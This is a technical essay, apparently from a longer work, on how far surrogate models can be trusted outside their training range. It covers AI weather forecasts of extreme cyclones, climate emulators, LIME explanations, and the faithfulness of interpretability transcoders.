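One can test a boundary accurately by training a surrogate on part of the range and evaluating it on the rest. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test whether a neural network could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. The network, FourCastNet, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

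They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger cyclones, and made five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015. The first contained all the data. For the second, they removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which roughly means every cyclone of Category 3 to 5. This removed a quarter of the data, so they made a control set of the same size by keeping all the strong storms and removing other samples at random. Of the last two sets, one lacked strong storms only in the western Pacific and the other only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each set, from different random starting weights, and tested all 25 on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, about Category 5 in ERA5.

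Hurricane Lee in 2023 is typical. In almost all of the 255 forecasts from networks trained on the full set, the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, as it did in almost all of those from the control networks. Networks trained without strong tropical storms forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly recover, with the pressure staying above 980 hectopascals for the five days. When the researchers started these networks from a storm that was already very strong, the networks forecast that it would weaken towards the intensities in the training data. None of these networks' forecasts for the 20 storms reached the lowest observed pressure. A forecaster would have had no warning, since the output looked like an ordinary Category 3 storm.

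The networks generalised better across regions. Those trained without strong western Pacific storms still forecast that the Pacific storms would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on everything. The Atlantic result was similar, but the test was milder because Atlantic storms make up only about 9% of the strong storms that the researchers removed worldwide.

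The model's success depended on whether the training data contained storms that work the same way. Even the set without strong tropical cyclones included many higher-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but these didn't help, which Sun and colleagues attribute to their different dynamics. Tropical cyclones get their energy from condensing water vapour and high-latitude storms from temperature contrasts, and low pressure goes with strong wind much more reliably in the tropics. A range check on pressure alone would have passed every Category 5 storm, just as checking each descriptor separately might pass the large, insoluble chemical.

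Ordinary scores didn't reveal the failure either. All versions were about equally accurate for global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. The missing storms are so rare that errors on them hardly change an average.

More recent evaluations of AI weather models are more favourable. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared four AI systems that each produce a range of possible forecasts with a leading physics-based system, using local monthly records broken in 2022. The AI systems scored better on heat and cold at almost every lead time, however far the record was broken, but their advantage on wind shrank as the margin grew. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reached the same conclusion for heat. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* by Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues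 (2026) evaluated forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones. One AI system located about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025 more accurately than the physics-based ensemble did, but the peak winds it forecast were still too weak.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also explain why earlier tests made AI models look worse. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees, the best single forecast of the average is 40. On the days that reach 42, this forecast will be two degrees too low, though nothing is wrong with it. Testing only on such days can account for some reported failures at extremes, but not for the result of Sun and colleagues, because their control networks were tested on the same 20 storms and did fairly well.

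An event that sets a record in one place is often ordinary elsewhere. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a later paper, Sun et al. (2026), on the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. Two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead. Sun et al. call this "translocation", and it may work when the training data has good analogues from other places. The two groups of results are therefore compatible, because AI models can do well beyond the local record and still fail on events more extreme than any of their kind in the whole training set.

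The boundary of the domain may also depend on the score used to draw it. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), a physics-based model forecasts record-breaking events much more often than AI models do, and it usually scores better when evaluators count only the events that happened. When they penalise false alarms more than misses, the AI models generally score better. This is a good reason to state the quantity and the accuracy along with the domain.

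### How climate emulators state their limits

Large climate models take too long to run for every emissions pathway that policymakers might consider, so the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used much simpler emulators in its Sixth Assessment Report to calculate global quantities such as average temperature. *Increased Importance of Earth System Model Emulators* describes how the panel calibrated and validated four of them, aiming to match its own estimates of several quantities, such as past warming, at once. Those estimates draw on more evidence than any single large model. The panel's working group on mitigation then used the calibrated emulators to assess emissions pathways.

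This procedure does more to establish which quantities an emulator can predict than which inputs it can handle. Meeting the constraints gives some reason to trust an emulator on global temperature, but none to trust it on rainfall in Kenya. It does not settle how well the emulator does on an unusual pathway. The hardest pathways are overshoots, in which the world warms past a target and people then cool it by removing more carbon dioxide than they emit. There is no historical record of an overshoot to calibrate against.

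Newer emulators of detailed climate fields face the same limit. In *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs*, Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari (2025) present an emulator of monthly temperature, rainfall, humidity and wind. They call it "an interpolation algorithm" and don't expect it to have skill beyond its training range. This states the domain unusually plainly, but a user still has to work out whether a given pathway lies within it.

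Modellers can also change the range where a surrogate is usable by choosing its training data. *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026) compares emulators of a mid-sized climate model, each trained on a different artificial emissions pathway. The emulator whose training pathway had a shorter period of net-negative emissions did slightly better on several pathways where emissions stay positive, but did poorly on long overshoots. A modeller who tested only on pathways with positive emissions would have picked this emulator, despite its smaller usable range.

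### Completeness and replacement scores

A transcoder's validation domain is roughly the original network's activations on the text used to train and test the transcoder. Its application domain can be very different. For example, a researcher may trace how the network processes a user's attempt to get around a safety rule, or suppress a feature so strongly that later layers receive activations that no text would produce.

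Ameisen and colleagues define two scores that show how much of an attribution graph the transcoder's features account for. Both begin with the share of each node's input that comes from error nodes. If $A_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the edge from node $s$ to node $t$, this share is

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{\sum_{s \in \text{errors}} |A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s} |A_{s \to t}|}.$$

Next, each node gets an influence $I_t$ on the output. The output node has an influence of 1, and every node passes its influence back to its sources in proportion to the absolute weights of its incoming edges. Features pass it on again, and it stops at token embeddings and error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of non-error input, weighted by influence, over the nodes that have inputs. The replacement score is the proportion of influence that ends at the token embeddings:

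$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-\epsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}, \qquad R = \frac{I_{\text{tokens}}}{I_{\text{tokens}} + I_{\text{errors}}}.$$

Suppose a graph has a single chain, from a token through two features to the output, and each of the three receiving nodes gets 20% of its input from an error node. Completeness $C$ is 0.8, because 80% of each node's input comes from tokens or features. Replacement $R$ is $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$, because the 20% is lost at each of the three steps. So $C$ measures how well the graph explains a typical step, and $R$ measures how well it explains the whole route from prompt to answer.

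On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while single-layer transcoders had 0.78 and 0.37. The steps are almost equally well explained in both graphs, so the replacement scores differ mainly because the graphs have different numbers of steps. If all the paths in each graph had the same length and the same error share at every step, the scores would imply about 2.2 steps for the cross-layer graph and 4 for the single-layer graph. This rough estimate fits the finding that cross-layer transcoders shorten long chains of similar features.

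The scores are computed for one prompt at a time and need no assumption about how similar prompts are to one another. They resemble the residual bound for a reduced-order model in this respect, except that the researcher must run the original network to get them. Low scores are a good reason to reject a graph. The error nodes that filled the graph of the scrambled malware request showed that the prompt lay outside the transcoder's range, whereas FourCastNet gave no comparable sign. High scores are only a weak reason to accept a graph, because they don't cover attention and because a transcoder could score 1 on both by reproducing every MLP output perfectly through features that have little to do with how the network computes it.

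A single score for a graph can also hide a part of the prompt where the replacement model fits poorly. If a long, ordinary prompt contains one scrambled word, the other tokens may keep the completeness score high. To answer a question about that word, the researcher should check the error share of the nodes on its tokens.

### What a stated domain for a transcoder would contain

By the National Research Council's standard, the claim "this transcoder is faithful" should specify a quantity, an accuracy and a domain. A better claim, with invented numbers, would be: "For Claude 3.5 Haiku and its 30-million-feature transcoder, on English questions of under 50 tokens about geography, when the replacement score is above 0.5, suppressing a group of features lowers the predicted logit in at least 80% of cases." The claim should include the network's version because further training can change the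 mechanism. It should also give the strength of the suppression, since weak and strong suppression are different conditions of use, and list known failures, such as on scrambled text.

The words "questions about geography" are the weakest part, since the network may not group prompts as a person would. A researcher could instead use leverage, computed from the transcoder's training activations. This would help sort a large collection of prompts before drawing graphs, though an activation with low leverage can still come from an unfamiliar mechanism.

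The cyclone experiment suggests how to find the boundary. A researcher could train one transcoder on ordinary text, another with every passage about, say, malware removed, and a control with the same amount of other text removed, then trace the same malware prompts with all three. The average reconstruction error probably wouldn't differ much, for the same reason that the global weather scores didn't.

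This would be feasible. Sun and colleagues needed about a week on four A100 graphics processors for each network, or about 16,800 processor-hours for all 25. A transcoder for the smaller Gemma 2 model takes an estimated 210 hours on a newer processor, so 25 would take about 5,250 hours.

If error nodes dominated the second transcoder's malware graphs, researchers would have reason to use the scores as a warning on other subjects with little training text. It would be worse if the graphs had little error and high scores but were made of features borrowed from other subjects. Researchers would then know that low error alone doesn't show that a prompt is within the range where the transcoder can be used, and they would have to test a graph's predictions on the original network even when nothing looked wrong.

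## Choosing the neighbourhood for a local surrogate

Someone who builds a local surrogate first chooses how far around one case the simple model has to fit the target, whereas users of a transcoder have to find out which inputs it covers after they have trained it. The choice of neighbourhood can reverse the explanation, and a reader who sees only the explanation can't tell which neighbourhood was used.

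### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME, the method the bank's analyst followed, as a way to explain any classifier from its outputs alone. One of the classifiers they explained sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism".

To explain the result for one post, LIME represents the post by the words in it, as a list $x'$ with a 1 for each word. It makes thousands of altered copies, each of which keeps a random number of randomly chosen words. A copy has its own list $z'$, with a 0 for each deleted word, and its own text $z$. LIME runs the classifier on $z$ and records the probability $f(z)$ of, say, "Atheism". It then gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original:

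$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

For text, $D$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 for two texts with the same mix of words and 1 for two texts with no words in common. The explanation is the linear function $w \cdot z'$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w\cdot z'\bigr)^2 + \Omega(w),$$

where $\Omega(w)$ is zero if at most $K$ words have non-zero weights and infinite otherwise, so a person has only $K$ weights to read. Finding the exact minimum takes too long. LIME therefore picks $K$ words with the lasso, a regression method that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits the weights of those words by least squares.

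For one post, the explanation contained "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to "Atheism". The classifier's 94% accuracy on held-out posts gave no reason to suspect this.

The user must choose which parts to delete (words, or patches of an image), what to put in their place, the distance $D$, the width $\sigma$, the number of copies, the limit $K$, and whether to use a linear model at all. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that some choices rule out a good explanation. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no selection of patches can explain why, because every patch has the tint. A linear model will also fail if the target is strongly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the result to the user.

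The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly a copy's weight falls as it becomes less similar to the original post. Suppose a post has 20 different words, each used once, and a copy keeps five of them. The cosine distance is 0.5, so the copy's weight is 0.02 if $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0.64 if $\sigma = 0.75$. With the smaller width, the explanation mostly describes how the classifier responds when a few words are removed, while with the larger width it also depends heavily on how the classifier responds to fragments of the post.

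### Opposite explanations of one function

A target with a single number as input shows how much this matters. Let $f(x) = x^3 - x$, and explain it at $x = 0$ with a least-squares line through uniform samples between $-a$ and $a$, all with equal weight. The line passes through the origin because $f(-x) = -f(x)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{E[x f(x)]}{E[x^2]} = \frac{a^4/5 - a^2/3}{a^2/3} = \frac{3a^2}{5} - 1.$$

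The table gives the slope for several neighbourhoods, with $R^2$, the share of the variance in $f$ that the line accounts for.

| Neighbourhood | Slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.85 | 0.99 |
| −1 to 1 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| −1.29 to 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −2 to 2 | 1.40 | 0.64 |
| −3 to 3 | 4.40 | 0.78 |

The true derivative at zero is −1. The line fitted over [−1, 1] slopes down, so a reader would conclude that raising $x$ lowers the output. The line fitted over [−2, 2] slopes up and fits almost as well. Each line describes its own interval correctly, because $f$ falls to −0.38 at $x = 0.58$, returns to zero at $x = 1$ and reaches 6 at $x = 2$. Which line to use depends on how far $x$ can be raised, with the first suited to an increase of 0.2 and the second to an increase of 2.

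The quality of the fit does not help in choosing between the intervals. A researcher who compared those with $a = 1$, 2 and 3 and kept the one with the highest $R^2$ would report a slope of +4.4. The slope also depends on the shape of the sampling distribution. Samples from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the uniform samples on [−1, 1] give a slope of exactly zero.

Shrinking the neighbourhood brings the slope of the line fitted to this cubic to −1, but it doesn't help with every model. The output of the bank's ensemble of decision trees is constant between thresholds, so a line fitted close enough to any applicant is usually flat and explains nothing. With text, the neighbourhood can only shrink so far, because even the closest possible copy lacks a whole word.

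Narrow neighbourhoods also need more samples, because LIME draws copies without regard to the kernel width and then gives most of them almost no weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this random sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. *GLIME* (2023) proves that the coefficients converge, with high probability, once the number of copies exceeds a bound that grows as $e^{4/\sigma^2}$. Reducing $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies this bound by about 160,000. Far fewer copies may be enough in practice, but a user who narrows the kernel without drawing more copies should expect less stable explanations.

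### When an important feature disappears

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME returns for tabular data, such as loan applications, when the target is linear and the right answer is therefore obvious. LIME divides the range of each feature into four boxes at the quartiles of the training data. For each perturbed copy of the case, it replaces a feature's value with 1 if the value falls in the same box as the case's, and with 0 otherwise. The coefficient for income therefore compares copies in the applicant's income quartile with copies outside it.

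Their main result is that, with enough copies, each coefficient is proportional to the target's partial derivative for that feature, and features that the target ignores get a coefficient of about zero. But the constant of proportionality differs between features. For example, LIME was applied to the target $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight more features that have no effect. With a bandwidth $\nu$ (which plays the role of $\sigma$) of 1, it gave the first two features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although they matter equally. With $\nu = 0.53$, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

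To see why, rearrange their formula for a feature whose true coefficient is $a_j$:

$$\beta_j = a_j \times \bigl(\text{average of } x_j \text{ inside the box} - \text{average of } x_j \text{ outside it}\bigr),$$

where both averages use LIME's weights. The weighted copies centre on a point between the training average and the case, and this centre moves towards the case as $\nu$ shrinks. When it reaches the middle of the box, the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero, however large $a_j$ is. Take a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a case at 0.5 in the quartile from 0 to 0.67, and $a_j = 10$. The formula gives a coefficient of 1.3 for $\nu = 1$, zero for $\nu = 0.69$ and −1.1 for $\nu = 0.5$. The narrowest of the three neighbourhoods gets the sign wrong for a perfectly linear target.

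This analysis measures distance between the actual values, whereas LIME's software by default measures it between the lists of ones and zeros. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the default. They again found explanations proportional to the coefficients of a linear target, but they also found artifacts that may mislead when the target is constant within boxes, as decision trees and the bank's model are.

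According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), when the target is smooth, LIME's coefficient for an image patch is close to the sum of the integrated gradients over the patch's pixels. Integrated gradients average the target's slope along a path from a baseline image to the real one. The coefficient therefore reflects the effect of removing the patch, which can differ greatly from the effect of slightly changing its brightness.

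Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that people can also deliberately make explanations of this kind misleading.

### No neighbourhood is best for every question

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proves that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME, all fit a linear model to the target near one input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in the loss that the fit minimises. Some match the target's values and others its slopes. On the cubic between −1 and 1, matching values gives a slope of −0.4, while matching slopes gives the average slope, which is zero.

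They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case loss that any model in the simple class can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its worst loss in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. For the cubic on [−2, 2], with absolute error as the loss, the best straight line is off by 2 at its worst points, so $d = 2$. The tangent at zero is nearly exact close to zero but off by 8 at $x = 2$.

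The proof finds an input where the explanation does badly and builds a neighbourhood that contains it. That neighbourhood may not matter to anyone, so the theorem doesn't count against a particular explanation. It does rule out calling an explanation the best one without naming the inputs it is meant for.

Han and colleagues propose choosing a method by testing whether its explanation recovers the target when the target is itself linear. Plain gradients pass this test for continuous inputs. LIME, as they analyse it, returns each weight multiplied by the input. For a target $3x_1$ at $x_1 = 5$, it gives 15, the feature's total contribution, while the gradient gives 3. Both numbers are correct, but a reader has to know which one a method reports. Methods that only switch features on and off can also miss an effect. At $x = 1$ the cubic has a slope of 2, but setting $x$ to zero leaves the output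 unchanged because $f(1) = f(0) = 0$.

Their experiments show that the same choice affects how researchers grade explanations, and so partly determines which method scores best. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country and explained 100 of its predictions. For each explanation, they altered the features it ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. If the ranking is good, the prediction should change little. When they set the features to zero, LIME and similar methods did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best.

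### Reporting how far an explanation holds

Researchers have adapted LIME many times. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) cites versions for graph networks, survival models, time series and images. More recent theory suggests that a new version will help little unless it comes with information about how far from the input its explanation holds.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation adds to the prediction. They start with a set of functions that might be the target and keep those that match the target's output at the input being explained. An explanation is informative if keeping only the functions that also agree with it leaves a less complex set, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. By this standard, the gradient at a point is uninformative if the target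 could be any differentiable function, because a function that fits the labels can be bent in a tiny region around the point to have the required gradient without changing anywhere else.

Günther and colleagues get the same result when, instead of arbitrary functions, they consider only functions that stay within a small distance of a straight line but may have tiny, steep wiggles. The worry is realistic for image models. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that networks built from ReLU units have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, which makes their explanations noisy. Many methods reduce this noise by explaining a smoother surrogate, and Mehrpanah and colleagues measure how much the surrogate's explanation differs from the original's. They also train networks with a smoothed version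 of ReLU, whose raw gradients are easier to read.

Günther and colleagues show that an explanation can become informative again if it includes a radius $r$ and a number $\delta$ such that the gradients at any two inputs within $r$ of the case differ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between those inputs. This works for any differentiable target whose gradients have a known upper limit. For the cubic at zero, the slope changes at a rate of $6x$, so $\delta = 6r$. With $r = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.6$, a reader can work out that $f(0.1)$ lies between −0.103 and −0.097, and the true value is −0.099. With $r = 1$ and $\delta = 6$, a reader can conclude only that $f(1)$ lies between −4 and 2, so even the direction of the change is unknown.

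The reader still has to trust whoever supplies $r$ and $\delta$. A developer can estimate them by computing gradients at many nearby inputs, but the samples may miss a sharp change in the gradient between those inputs. Proving that the values hold for a large network would run into the difficulties that Ladner and Althoff met with a single layer of GPT-2.

### LIME and the local replacement model

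Like a LIME explanation, a local replacement model is built for a single case. LIME fits a linear model to many perturbed copies of the case, and that model need not match the original on the case itself. Garreau and von Luxburg show that even when the original is linear, LIME's prediction for the case is generally off by an amount that more copies don't remove. A local replacement model matches the original network exactly on its prompt, but its construction guarantees nothing about altered prompts.

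Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, but a Taylor approximation would match the original model's slope at the chosen input as well as its value. The local replacement model is more like a surrogate trained on a wide range of inputs and then shifted to be right at one of them.

The cubic shows the difference at $x = 0.5$. The "local line" in the table is the least-squares line fitted within 1 unit of that point. The "shifted surrogate" is the line fitted over [−2, 2], moved down by 1.075 so that it equals the cubic at 0.5.

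| | $x = 0.5$ | $x = 0.6$ | $x = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | −0.375 | −0.384 | 1.875 |
| Local line | 0.125 | 0.160 | 0.475 |
| Tangent | −0.375 | −0.400 | −0.625 |
| Shifted surrogate | −0.375 | −0.235 | 1.025 |

The local line has the wrong sign at the point it explains. The shifted surrogate is exact there, but between 0.5 and 0.6 it rises by 0.14 while the target falls slightly. At 1.5 it is the most accurate of the three, because the wide fit it came from captured the general upward trend. A transcoder trained on varied text could similarly be exact on the prompt and roughly right about large changes, but wrong about small ones.

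LIME's neighbourhood consists of other inputs, so it supports claims about which parts of the input matter. To explore the neighbourhood of a local replacement model, researchers keep the prompt fixed and change activations inside the network, so they can test claims about internal steps.

The size of the change also matters when interpreting an attribution graph. An edge is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a derivative, which has the same form as gradient × input, another of the eight methods analysed by Han and colleagues. They show that this method describes the effect of scaling the input by a factor just below 1. In the local replacement model, an edge applies equally to slightly reducing the earlier feature and removing it, because that feature's direct effect on the later one's input is linear. The original network's MLPs are not linear, so the same edge could be accurate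 there for a 1% reduction but inaccurate for complete removal.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the local model by making the same changes in it and in the original network and comparing the effects. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4, and the disagreement grew considerably over later layers. If the error is normalized by the squared size of the original network's response, a similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so most of the early error is in the response's direction rather than its size. The researchers froze the original network's attention patterns for this comparison, so the measurements leave out any disagreement that arises because a change redirects attention.

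A published LIME explanation should include which parts the method deleted, the distance measure, the width and the number of copies. It should also include the surrogate's error on the case itself and on copies held out of the fit, which Han and colleagues say LIME's implementations don't usually do. Repeating the procedure with new random copies shows how much the weights vary. The most useful addition would be the explanation at a narrower and a wider setting. For the cubic, this would mean reporting a slope of −0.4 within 1 unit of zero and +1.4 within 2, with the sign changing when the neighbourhood extends about 1.3 units from zero.

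Researchers who base a claim on a local replacement model should report the replacement score, the strength of the suppression, the number of layers over which the two models still agreed, and whether they let attention respond. They should also try several strengths, including weak ones, because suppressing a feature completely gives evidence about removing it but very little about what happens when it is slightly less active.

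## How a surrogate can match the original and work differently

Nobody knows exactly how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at "Austin", so nobody can check the attribution graph for that prompt against the model's actual mechanism. Researchers can do this check on small networks whose mechanism they already know, by fitting a transcoder and seeing whether it recovers that mechanism. Sometimes the transcoder reproduces the network's outputs almost perfectly but computes them differently.

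### A feature for one repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team, starts with a network that computes absolute values. For each coordinate of its input it has two neurons:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i) = |x_i|.$$

When each coordinate of the training inputs was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, a transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, all equal to the point $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds

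$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(w\,p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $w$ is a weight and $b$ a threshold. The feature fires on $p$ and outputs $p$, which is correct because the absolute value of 1 is 1. But the original network treats $p$ like any other input and has no neuron for it.

The sparsity penalty explains why the feature appears. A transcoder that copies the original's neurons needs three active features on $p$, one for each coordinate that equals 1. The extra feature does the same job alone. Since the penalty grows roughly with the number of active features, using the extra feature instead removes two features' worth of penalty each time $p$ comes up. The total reduction depends on the frequency of $p$ and the weight of the penalty, and Olah found that the product of the two controls whether such features form.

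A feature like this would be correct if the original network had memorised $p$ too. Language models very likely memorise some passages, so a researcher who finds a feature for one passage can't tell from the feature alone whether the network memorised it or only the transcoder did.

### Matching slopes as well as values

The extra feature matches the original at $p$ but not near it. With invented values of $w = 2$ and $b = 5$, its activation on $p$ is $2 \times 3 - 5 = 1$. If the first coordinate drops to 0.9, the original outputs 0.9, 1 and 1 for the first three coordinates. The feature's activation falls to $2 \times 2.9 - 5 = 0.8$, so if it is the only active feature, the transcoder outputs 0.8 for all three.

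The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of these slopes, with a row for each output and a column for each input. At $p$, the Jacobians for the first three coordinates are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah adds a penalty on the difference between them to the transcoder's training loss:

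$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between entries. Here it is $3 \times 1 + 6 \times 4 = 27$. Other values of $w$ and $b$ can reduce it, but not below 2. A single feature's Jacobian is one column vector times one row vector, and no matrix of that form gets closer to the identity. Three separate features bring it to zero.

Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would take far too long, so the method multiplies both Jacobians by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average. With this term in the loss, the feature for $p$ disappeared, but the features for the three coordinates were still slightly off.

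Olah calls the note very preliminary and describes two possible problems with the method. Training could satisfy the penalty with features that have steep slopes but thresholds so high that they are barely active, which would match the Jacobian without matching the mechanism. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the original spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian has one large component for the feature and about nine small ones for the rest, and a transcoder need not copy those nine.

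In a real model the match is poor. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians for Google's Gemma 3 4B, where 1 would mean they are proportional. Nearly all of that comes from features that almost copy a single neuron, and the remaining features alone reach about 0.05. Part of the gap may come from small components that a transcoder should ignore, which the measurement doesn't separate out. The measurement also covers only slopes, so it doesn't show how well the transcoder predicts the effect of a large change.

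Transcoders did better in a language model with known units. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active on each token, so its output is always a sum of at most eight known vectors. They fitted a transcoder of the same width and sparsity to one layer, then paired each neuron's output vector with the most similar output vector in the transcoder. The average cosine similarity was 0.709, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's output.

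So transcoders recover much of the true structure. But a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, even though this transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was only 0.01. The average similarity gives rarely used neurons the same weight as common ones, while mistakes on rare neurons barely affect the reconstruction loss, which may explain some of the difference.

### A two-step calculation done in one step

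Olah argues that a transcoder can't work very differently from the original model, because at every layer it has to predict the true MLP output from the true residual stream. Similarly, a sorting program that must match another program's memory after every step is probably running the same algorithm. This argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to later layers. The surrogate can then match every intermediate state without using those states to compute the next one.

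*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a network that the researchers built by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1). \end{aligned}$$

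The second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

Every one of these values has its own direction in the residual stream, so they don't interfere with each other.

When $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, the first layer computes $e = \text{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$ and $h = \text{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$, while $f$ and $g$ are both $\text{ReLU}(-3) = 0$. The second layer computes $i = \text{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$, so the expression is true. If $c$ changes to 1, $h$ drops to 0 and $i = \text{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$.

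A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. It is a lookup table from inputs to answers, built from eight first-layer features. Four of them correspond to the four inputs that make the expression true, and each writes the intermediate results and the final answer together. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the results that go with it.

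Four features of the first kind would be enough to compute the final answer:

$$\begin{aligned} i = {} & \text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3) + \text{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3) \\ & + \text{ReLU}(b - a + c - d - 3) + \text{ReLU}(b - a - c + d - 3). \end{aligned}$$

On the input above, the second term is $4 - 3 = 1$ and the others are 0. The formula never uses $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

The two mechanisms behave differently if the first layer's results are set to zero before the second layer reads them. In the original network, $i$ becomes $\text{ReLU}(0 - 1) = 0$ on every input, so the network can no longer recognise a true expression. The lookup table still gives 1 for the input above, because it reads $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ directly. An attribution graph drawn from this transcoder would show the inputs leading straight to the answer and omit the step that the original depends on.

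The researchers also trained a separate transcoder for each layer. The second layer's transcoder read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and was active only when the expression was true, as in the original.

### Why training can favour the shortcut

By a rough count, a lookup table can be sparser than the real mechanism. If the transcoder copied the five neurons, each XOR would activate one feature on half the inputs and the AND would activate one on a quarter of them, for an average of $0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25$ active features. The sparsest table would have one feature for each of the 12 inputs, out of 16, on which any neuron is active. No two features would fire together, so the average would be $12/16 = 0.75$.

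The trained transcoder had about two active features per input, more than copying the neurons would need, so it is not that sparsest table. The toy model shows that training can learn a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence that optimizing for sparsity caused this. The main argument for that is the form of the loss.

The sparsity penalty counts a cross-layer feature's activation once, however many layers the feature writes to. Anthropic's loss multiplies the activation by the length of a single vector made by joining the feature's decoder vectors for all layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. The penalty also levels off for strongly active features, so writing to extra layers often adds even less to it.

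That discount is useful when later layers only repeat what an earlier one wrote, as in the chain of Copenhagen features that a cross-layer transcoder collapsed. The discount also applies when a later layer computes something new. The researchers propose penalising the length for each layer separately, but they had not tried it. A reader who tried it informally on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how the active features were spread across the layers.

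### Signs of the same thing in GPT-2 and Gemma

The researchers then looked for this collapse in language models, where they had no known mechanism to compare the transcoder with. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small, with about 12 to 15 active features per layer on average. The first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Single-layer transcoders trained under the same conditions had similar numbers in every layer, so the pattern is not simply a property of GPT-2's activations.

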